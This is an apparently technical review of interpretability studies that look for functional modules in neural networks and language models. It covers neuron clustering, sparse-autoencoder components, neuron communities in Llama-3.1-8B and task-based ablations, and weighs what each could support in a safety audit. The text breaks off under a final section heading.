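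### Testing whether the clusters do anything

Béna and Goodman's toy networks showed that a group of strongly connected neurons need not have a function of its own. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) proposed two tests for clusters in image classifiers. A cluster is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond consistently to the same input features.

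They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This gave each piece a percentile $p_i$, with low values meaning that it was more important or coherent than the random groups. They summarised the $n$ percentiles in a network with the Fisher statistic,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

which would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups. For importance, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.54.

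The statistic gives much more weight to very low percentiles than to high ones. If half the pieces are at the 2.5th percentile and half at the 97.5th, the statistic is (3.69 + 0.03)/2, or 1.86, even though half the pieces matter less than almost any random group. Something similar happened when Hod and colleagues used the weights of a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network to cluster it. The statistic was 1.50, but removing the typical piece did less damage than removing a random group. The clustering had found some unusually important groups among many unimportant ones.

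The coherence results were also mixed. Hod and colleagues generated an image designed to excite all the neurons in a cluster at once, and a single image usually excited a real cluster more than a random group of neurons. But the clusters showed almost no specialisation in particular classes of object, and in several networks, removing a real cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The neurons in a cluster seemed to share some visual feature, but no cluster could be matched to a single class such as dogs. Hod and colleagues say that their method does not identify what a cluster does or how clusters relate, so they recommend it for deciding which clusters to study further.

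The 2020 paper had made a first attempt to map how groups depend on each other by removing them in pairs. It conjectures that if removing group X does no further damage once group Y is gone, everything X computes must pass through Y. An auditor could use such a map to find interfaces between groups. But the inference is shaky, because the same result would appear if removing Y alone had already ruined the task. The paper also warns that such partial transparency could give people false assurance that a system is safe.

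### Clusters of activity in Qwen2.5

Clustering by activity needs example inputs as well as the network. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 8,400 text samples in seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation, and kept 1,400 for testing.

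For each MLP neuron $u$ and sample $s$, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over the sample's tokens. They then rescaled the result so that $A_{u,s}$ says how many standard deviations the neuron's activity on that sample is above or below its average over all samples. The algorithm divides the neurons into groups $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and the samples into matching groups $S_1,\dots,S_K$, and each pair $(U_k,S_k)$ counts as one module. It looks for the division that maximises the product of two quantities:

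$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{u\in U_k,\,s\in S_k}A_{u,s}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

The first, activation modularity, is the average activity of neurons on their own module's samples. The second, the balance score, stops the algorithm from producing one huge module and several tiny ones.

The balance score has a large influence on the result. Suppose 100 neurons and 100 samples are divided into two modules. If each module has 50 neurons and 50 samples, $B$ is 2,500. If one has 80 of each and the other has 20 of each, $B$ falls to about 753, and the uneven division scores higher overall only if its activation modularity is more than 3.3 times as high. A model that used most of its neurons for one function could therefore be divided into modules of misleadingly similar size.

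Checking every possible division would take far too long, so Yu and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score. It then does the same for each sample, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. No single move can improve the final division, but it may not be the best one overall.

For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, activation modularity was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for K-means, a standard clustering method. The balance score was about 74 percent higher than for K-means, so most of the improvement in the combined score came from more even sizes. A modularity of 0.70 means that neurons were on average 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's samples, though they can still be active on other modules' samples.

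Yu and colleagues require every neuron to belong to exactly one module, to simplify the problem. They say that the assignment represents the neuron's primary function and that one could look for its other functions afterwards. Earlier studies that they cite, which did not impose this rule, found considerable overlap between the neurons for different functions. Because the rule prevents modules from sharing neurons, the study gives no evidence about how sharply divided the model's own organisation is.

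The researchers also choose the number of modules. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the "Algorithmic Programming" module found with $K=10$ splits into several programming modules with $K=20$. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. Some broad labels, such as programming, mathematics and writing, recur at every setting, which supports their view. But an algorithm set to produce 20 groups will produce 20 even if the skills form a continuous range with no natural boundaries. Another language model wrote the labels by describing what the samples that most activated each module had in common. When there were only five modules, two of the labels, "Short, Direct Queries" and one for text in languages other than English, described the prompts more than what the neurons compute.

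Yu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a sample's category from the average activity of each module. In the largest model, it was right 75 percent of the time with ten modules and 82 percent with 15. Random guessing among seven equally common categories would be right 14 percent of the time. But the same classifier reached 71 and 79 percent with K-means clusters, which divide the neurons quite differently, so high accuracy does not show that the module boundaries are in the right place.

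They ran no causal tests. Their heat map shows that each group of neurons is much less active on other modules' samples, and they take this to mean that the modules interact little. Low activity is weak evidence for that, because a neuron that is only slightly active on programming questions could still send information that the programming neurons need. Ruling this out would require changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect.

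### Components that researchers could switch and combine

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Their main experiment was changing the activations of whole groups. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they used existing autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer.

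They built components from a prompt in four steps:

1. Record the five strongest features at each token in each layer.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens has a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large collection of text, as well as features with no remaining links.
4. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a component.

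The third step removes features that are too general to interpret. It also makes the components look more separate than they are, because features active in many contexts are the most likely to link components.

The prompts covered facts about ten countries, translations of eleven words, and changes to eight verbs, such as putting them in the past tense. Each prompt combined a concept (China) with a relation (capital city). No one specified which features the algorithm should group, but Deng and colleagues chose the concepts and relations in advance, so the method is only partly unsupervised.

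The model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent as the capital of China. With the China component ablated, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so it still seemed to be predicting a capital city. With the capital-city component ablated instead, the most likely next words were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12 percent.

Deng and colleagues then replaced the China component with the Nigeria one by ablating the first and amplifying the second, which made the model answer "Abuja". When they also replaced the capital-city component with the one for languages, the model answered "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

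| What they changed | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation only | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The last row matters most for an audit that combines results about parts. If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, both would work in about 89 percent of cases for countries, 74 percent for translations and 11 percent for verbs. The actual result was close to this prediction for countries, but not for translations or verbs. With verbs, Deng and colleagues almost never got the model to switch to giving a synonym, an antonym or the past tense.

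These experiments show that the components can control the model's answers, at least for simple facts. They are weaker evidence of how the model normally works. Amplifying a component sets its features to values they may never reach together without intervention, and each change also replaced the model's own activations with the autoencoder's approximation. For the country task, Deng and colleagues picked components partly by their effects, ablating candidates and keeping those that changed the answer systematically. For the other tasks, no single component worked well enough, so they merged several. However, they tested the components on prompts worded differently from those used to find them, which makes it less likely that the results depend on a particular phrasing.

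The features' automatic descriptions were often misleading. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. An auditor who searched the descriptions for a dangerous topic could easily miss the relevant component.

### How Goodfire's method finds neuron communities

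The largest search so far without predefined tasks comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, using ten million text prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. They added about 500,000 more prompts from sources such as computer code and quizzes.

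For each prompt $x$, they estimated how much every neuron affected the model's most likely next token $\hat{y}$. If $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last position in the prompt, its attribution score is

$$a(x)=\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial h}\right|.$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much the log probability of $\hat{y}$ would change if the activation were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, so silencing it should cut the token's probability to roughly 55 percent of its previous value. Such estimates take little compute but can be wrong for large changes. Shilov and colleagues checked the scores against neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 linked to addition and 14 of the 15 linked to calculations with weekdays.

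They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 of about 430,000 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons.

Next, they counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together. Neurons that score highly on many prompts will often coincide by chance, so the method converts each count into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. For example, if two neurons each appear on 1 percent of ten million prompts, they should coincide by chance about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. They would have to coincide about 1,250 times to reach a z-score of 8, the minimum for an edge in the graph.

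The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. Its objective adds up the edge weights inside each group and subtracts a constant $\gamma$, the resolution, for every pair of neurons in the same group. Merging two groups improves the total only if the average edge weight between them is above $\gamma$. A higher resolution therefore gives smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were each among the top scorers on more than a fifth of prompts.

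### Three causal tests

Leiden will divide any graph it receives, so the communities are only candidates until something else confirms them. Shilov and colleagues tested them on about nine million new prompts. For each prompt and community, they looked at different sets of layers $S$ in which the community has neurons. They replaced activations with zeros at the last position and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output. A community passed if, for some $S$, it met three conditions:

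- Community necessity: silencing the community's neurons in $S$ gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: silencing all MLP neurons in $S$ except the always-on ones also gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: silencing all MLP neurons in $S$ except the community and the always-on ones gives a divergence of at most 0.2.

If the model was almost certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about half, and 0.2 means it stayed above about 80 percent. Without the layer test, any community would seem sufficient for a prediction to which the MLP neurons in $S$ contributed nothing, because silencing all of them would do no harm.

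The sufficiency test leaves all the attention heads working, along with the MLP blocks in all other layers and everything at earlier positions in the text, so passing it doesn't show that a community can do a job alone. Using zeros as replacement values may also make the communities look more self-sufficient than they are. *Through the Looking Glass* found that zeros made circuits look far more self-sufficient than values taken from other inputs did. Shilov and colleagues used only zeros, so their study doesn't show whether the communities would pass with values from other inputs.

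### How much of the model the communities explain

At least one community passed for one or more layers on 10.3 percent of the new prompts. A single community passed for at least four layers on 8.7 percent of prompts and for at least twelve on 3.3 percent. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, at least one still passed for one or more layers on 6.7 percent of prompts.

The 10.3 percent is the share of prompts for which a community explains what the MLP neurons in at least one layer contribute, while the rest of the model runs normally. Coverage in the sense an audit needs would be lower.

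Communities have many chances to pass, since there are thousands of them and each can succeed on any of several sets of layers. Shilov and colleagues therefore built a random baseline by swapping neurons between communities within each layer, which keeps the size of each community and the layers it spans. They ran this baseline in a separate experiment with one million prompts instead of ten million, so its coverage should be compared with that of the real communities in the same experiment. The real communities covered 9.94 percent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91 percent, so about 7 percentage points depend on having the right neurons together. The shuffled communities probably succeed as often as they do because some single neurons are powerful enough to pass the tests when grouped with almost any others.

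The same experiment also casts doubt on clustering by activity alone. When Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were, without estimating their effect on the output, coverage fell to between 2.5 and 2.7 percent, slightly below the shuffled baseline, which kept the neurons chosen by attribution. This shows that neurons can be active together without controlling predictions together. It does not refute Yu and colleagues' modules, because their algorithm is different and makes much larger groups.

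Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, classify 5,281 of the communities from examples to find out what they do. All 5,281 came from a single resolution and had passed on at least ten prompts. The table's last column gives the share of the prompts that these communities explain, not of all prompts.

| Behaviour | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
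| Common phrases ("each other") | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of these functions are small and concrete. Nine neurons in nine layers determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". A group of 42 neurons helps with multiplication, and without it the model's top answer to "799 = 17 ×" changes from 47 to 43. Another group only lowers the probability of the word "fraction". Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels for these functions may be inaccurate or too broad.

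Retrieval and computation are closer to the abilities that interest safety auditors, but they make up only 2.9 percent of the explained prompts. All communities at this resolution cover at most 5.7 percent of prompts, so retrieval and computation account for less than 0.2 percent of the total. None of the eight classes concerns deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Prompts taken from encyclopaedia articles and mathematics pages would rarely call for such behaviour, so the search was unlikely to find it.

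### Six neurons for the word after "an"

English speakers use "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that has just read "an" should predict a word such as "essential" rather than "crucial". One of the communities seems responsible for this behavior. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 percent of which ended in "an".

Those prompts include only the community's successes, so they cannot show how reliably it handles the article. Shilov and colleagues therefore took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and examined six of the community's neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Silencing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while silencing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When they instead silenced everything else in those layers' MLP blocks except four always-on neurons, the median divergence was only 0.053, so these ten of the layers' 86,016 neurons were nearly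 enough to preserve the prediction.

Silencing almost all the MLP neurons in the six layers, including the community, gave a median divergence of 3.15, compared with 4.99 from silencing the community alone. The other neurons in these layers apparently make the prediction worse when the community is missing. Their effect on the output depends on what the community does, and an auditor who tested them separately from the community would not see this.

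Silencing the community made little difference on a few prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" without any rule about vowels. So even this simple behaviour has more than one cause.

Six neurons have only 64 possible subsets, and Shilov and colleagues tested all of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers silent throughout, apart from the always-on ones. These are some of the results:

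| Community neurons left active | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can do most of the six neurons' work alone, yet removing it has little effect on the model when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. An auditor who silenced one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters, although together they are essential.

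Other communities work differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, silencing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An auditor cannot know which pattern to expect without testing combinations of neurons, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the community. The multiplication community, with 42 neurons, has more than four trillion. These tests cover only redundancy within a community, but other parts of the model may also compensate for a loss, an effect known as self-repair.

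### What the tests leave open

The "an" community is the best candidate for a module so far, and an auditor might want to write a contract requiring it to raise the probability of words that start with a vowel sound when the text ends in the article "an". The tests support the claim that it usually does this, but they do not show that it does nothing else. A community can affect the model's output on thousands of other prompts too weakly to pass the tests, or do so together with neurons outside it. Shilov and colleagues did not measure such leakage, so the communities' causal isolation remains untested.

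The method also cannot represent a neuron that does two jobs equally, because at each resolution Leiden puts every neuron in only one group, as Yu and colleagues' algorithm does. Pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap and raises coverage to 10.3 percent of prompts, from 5.7 percent at the best single resolution. An auditor who needed one set of parts with no overlap would lose nearly half of that coverage.

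Shilov and colleagues report that the communities they find depend on the resolution and on the text used to build the graph. Searching with only the original prompts led to the same six resolutions as searching with the new ones. But the individual communities could still differ if someone repeated the analysis with other text, even if total coverage were similar.

The study examines only the last position of the prompt. To answer "2+5=", a model may use some neurons to process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions and others to add them at the end, and this method can find only the second group. It also leaves out attention heads, which carry information between positions. Many behaviours that matter for safety develop over a long conversation, so the method could easily miss a part responsible for one of them.

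The 10.3 percent is not an upper limit on how much of the model consists of small, reusable groups, because the prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, the attribution score may miss its neurons, or Leiden may split them up. Some of the remaining predictions may instead depend on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. The study cannot distinguish these cases, but an auditor would need to, because a better search would help only where such groups exist.

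## Neuron groups defined by tasks and tested by removal

Goodfire's search mostly found communities for phrases, formatting and grammar. To find the neurons behind abilities such as arithmetic or social reasoning, researchers usually start with examples of each task. They rank a model's neurons by importance to each task and measure how much the top-ranked groups overlap. Then they remove the top-ranked neurons for one task and test the model on the others. If removing one group damages arithmetic but spares grammar, and removing another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different neurons. Neuropsychologists draw similar conclusions from patients with damage to different parts of the brain.

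The researcher has to choose the tasks, the kind of component to rank, how many components to keep and what to substitute for the removed ones. Studies that made these choices differently have reached different conclusions.

### Functional experts in older models

In an early study of this kind, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for modules in two models that are now old, T5 and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Every second layer has several small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to one of them. T5 has ordinary MLP blocks, so the researchers used an existing method to divide its neurons into expert-sized groups without changing what the model computes.

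They tested the neurons on 576 yes-or-no problems. Of these, 529 involved telling two senses of a word apart, 39 involved recognising true facts, and eight came from standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each problem, they measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the right answer and picked the top 1 percent of neurons in each layer. An expert counted as functional if it held more of these neurons than chance would explain.

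In T5, 34 percent of experts were functional for word senses, 21 percent for facts and 12 percent for tasks. When the researchers assigned neurons to experts at random, the figures were 25 percent, 6 percent and under 1 percent. The random figure for word senses is high because a neuron that is good at one word-sense problem tends to be good at others, which breaks the test's assumption that the problems are independent. The evidence for real grouping is therefore much stronger for facts and tasks.

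Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the T5 experts that best predicted the answers in four datasets. Disturbing a tenth of the experts in the last four layers, about 3 percent of all experts, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6 percent of the neurons in those layers, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of top-ranked individual neurons. They conclude that neurons within an expert work together. The damage also extended to five datasets not used to choose the experts, which the researchers saw as a good sign because it showed that the experts matter beyond the original tasks. An auditor would also need to know which abilities the damage spares, but this experiment only measured other classification tasks.

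Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and tracked how each expert and neuron ranked on each problem. For experts, the correlation between rankings at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training, while individual neurons took about 75 percent of training to settle. Averages over many neurons fluctuate less than single neurons, but this can't fully explain the difference, because random groups of neurons also settled more slowly than the experts.

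This suggests that a model's coarse organisation forms early, but it doesn't show that an auditor could certify an expert at that point and skip the rest of training. A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints still allows drift. If the changes from one checkpoint to the next were unrelated, the correlation would fall to about 0.35 after ten checkpoints. A contract would also have to describe what the neurons inside the expert compute, and those neurons are still changing.

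### The language localiser

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localiser, which compares brain activity while a person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi et al. (2024) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They selected the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. Setting these units to zero harmed the models' language performance more than zeroing the same number of other units. Similar contrasts for reasoning gave mixed results.

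A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), was more discouraging. The researchers tested 11 language models and five models that also handle images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the top 1 percent of units and, as controls, 1 percent chosen at random and the 1 percent with the lowest activation.

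Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the control units on any benchmark, but removing the least active units did on a set of mathematics problems. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units reduced performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their contrasts were too narrow, since the theory-of-mind localiser used only ten stories of each kind and the mathematics localiser used only addition and subtraction.

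The problem may also lie in the method. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that a few neurons in large models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Their activations are likely to differ greatly between almost any two sets of texts. Models also depend on these neurons so heavily that even rounding their values can ruin performance. A localiser could therefore pick them out, and zeroing them would harm the model's language whether or not they had any particular role in it.

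This explanation does not fit every localiser study. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a similar method to compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. As a check, they randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". If the method always picked the same few outliers, it should have picked them here too, but the groups it found in separate halves of the data overlapped by only about 1 percent.

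Both later studies ranked values in the residual stream instead of MLP neurons. Setting one of those values to zero deletes everything earlier components wrote there, so the damage may come from losing several functions.

### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using a method called attribution patching. It needs minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". If neuron $i$ has activation $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ on the original prompt and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ on the alternative, its score is

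$$a_i=\left(z_i^{\text{orig}}-z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative as the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and the derivative is 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. Giving the neuron its "key" value should therefore reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.6. The score is zero for a neuron that responds to the number of keys but doesn't influence the verb, whereas an activity-based localiser could still select that neuron.

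The score is a straight-line estimate, like Goodfire's, but it compares each activation with its value on another prompt, while Goodfire compared it with zero. The difference matters for an audit because a neuron that signals an upcoming verb may be equally active on both prompts and so score zero, even if the model could not answer without it. Attribution patching therefore finds the neurons that carry the distinction between the two prompts, and can miss neurons the model needs for both.

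### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues divided their 46 tasks into four domains according to which network of the human brain is thought to support them:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), covering arithmetic, logic, computer code and simple algorithms.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object will float or sink.
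- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring that someone who goes to the gym every day wants to exercise.

For many of the tasks, nobody has directly checked which brain network people use, so the assignments of tasks to networks are partly hypotheses. The researchers kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions. For each task, they then took the top 0.1 percent of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

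Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. If the groups are equal in size, two tasks share about 23 percent of their top neurons within a domain and about 6 percent across domains, so most of the top neurons differ even between tasks in the same domain. The overlap between domains is small, but it is about 60 times the overlap expected between random groups of this size.

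A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps, without domain labels, nearly reproduced the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The pattern of overlaps was also similar across the six models, which come from four families.

For the removal test, the researchers applied counterfactual ablation to one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. On a grammar problem, for instance, they replaced the arithmetic neurons' values with misleading ones from the other prompt of the grammar pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

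| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

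The average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points.

Social reasoning is the weakest case. Removing its neurons lowered scores more within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Removing the other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from removing the social neurons. An auditor worried about deception would probably care most about this domain, which includes tasks about what people believe and want.

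The large drops also depend on the misleading values. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers repeated the test with mean and zero ablation:

| Domain | Misleading values | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
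| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

These are losses within each domain. Losses in other domains were below one point when the neurons' values were replaced with averages or zeros, so the neurons remained selective. But the model still solved most of the problems when it only lost these neurons' information and wasn't given wrong information. Other neurons must either already do the same work or compensate for the loss.

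### Checks on the 46-task result

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary and often a prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. The neuron overlaps might therefore reflect similar wording instead of similar reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of four similarity measures reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the figure for clustering by neurons. Wording seems to explain only part of the overlap, because tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons in a regression that controlled for prompt similarity. The effect was much smaller with the best measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

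The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. It got both versions right on 77 percent of language problems but on only 3 to 9 percent of problems in the other domains, where guessing would give 25 percent. It usually preferred the same answer for both versions, so it was missing the detail that distinguished them. The overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The ratio was between 3.5 and 5.9 in the six larger models.

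The method does not produce four clear domains from the same prompts in every model, so the result is less likely to be an artefact. But GPT-2 small also differs from the other models in size, age and training. A more decisive control would compare models of similar design that differ mainly in whether they can solve the tasks.

### Circuits for language tasks

Hanna and colleagues asked a similar question about circuits and got a less clear-cut answer. They compared five "formal" tasks, which concern correct grammar and word use, with five "functional" tasks, which use language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. What the 46-task study calls formal reasoning falls under their functional tasks, so their formal tasks are called language tasks below.

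Their circuits consist of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. They scored each edge with a version of attribution patching that averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts, because the simple estimate is often inaccurate. Then they kept the highest-scoring edges and replaced the signals on all the others with values from the alternative prompt. They measured what survived by the circuit's faithfulness,

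$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ the circuit's score, and $m_\varnothing$ the score when the whole model runs on the alternative prompt. If these are 0.9, 0.66 and −0.7, then $F$ is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

The median Jaccard index between two language circuits was 0.15, barely above the 0.11 between a language circuit and a functional one. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the groups did not match the division between language and other abilities. They found no unified language network of the kind neuroscientists describe in the brain.

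All the circuits included every MLP block, and the edges they shared mostly ran between MLP blocks throughout the model. Hanna and colleagues call this the MLP backbone. Removing the shared edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

A different measure did separate the two kinds of task. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. The median was 0.11 for language circuits run on other language tasks. Between language and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering by this measure put all the language tasks together, and the separation became clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single output values instead of edges. Language tasks do seem to share some functions. But a typical language circuit recovers only about a ninth of the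 performance on another language task, so an auditor could not test one and assume that the test covers the rest.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Top neurons | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters | Five, with 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| Units | MLP neurons | Edges between components |
| Selection | Top 0.1% | Enough for a faithfulness of 0.85 (about 0.7% to 3% of edges) |
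| Overlap among language tasks | 9.9% (mean) | 15% (median) |
| Overlap between language and other tasks | 1.0% (mean) | 11% (median) |

The circuit study found more overlap between language tasks and other tasks, but no less overlap among language tasks. This may be partly because an edge between two MLP blocks carries the output of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same edge while relying on different neurons inside the blocks.

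The number of units also matters. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger groups. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses come from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
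| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

At 5 percent, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between them, about the same as the ratio between the circuit study's 15 and 11 percent. The match may be a coincidence, because the units are different, but it suggests that both results could be true of the same model. The most influential neurons may be specialised, while the larger set needed for a whole task contains many components that also serve other tasks.

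The choice of language tasks may also have helped. Han and colleagues tested roughly the same five kinds of language task as Hanna and colleagues, then added three versions of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this boy", "those boys"). Agreement tasks appear to share unusually many units inside language models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that determiner–noun agreement tasks shared 69 percent of their top units on average, subject–verb agreement tasks shared 40 percent, and tasks in some other categories, such as quantifiers, shared almost none. A study with many agreement tasks is therefore more likely to find a unified language group than one that covers a wider range of grammar, and the group it finds may be closer to an agreement group.

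Results also differ between models. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the top 1 percent of units for each phenomenon, average accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but by only 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The phenomena with the most consistent units also did not show the largest drops, so an auditor could find the same group every time and still learn little about how much the model depends on it.

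Running both methods on the same models and tasks could show which of these differences matters most. Until someone does this, an auditor has reason to trust the broad division between domains more than any particular boundary.

### What the removal results mean for an audit

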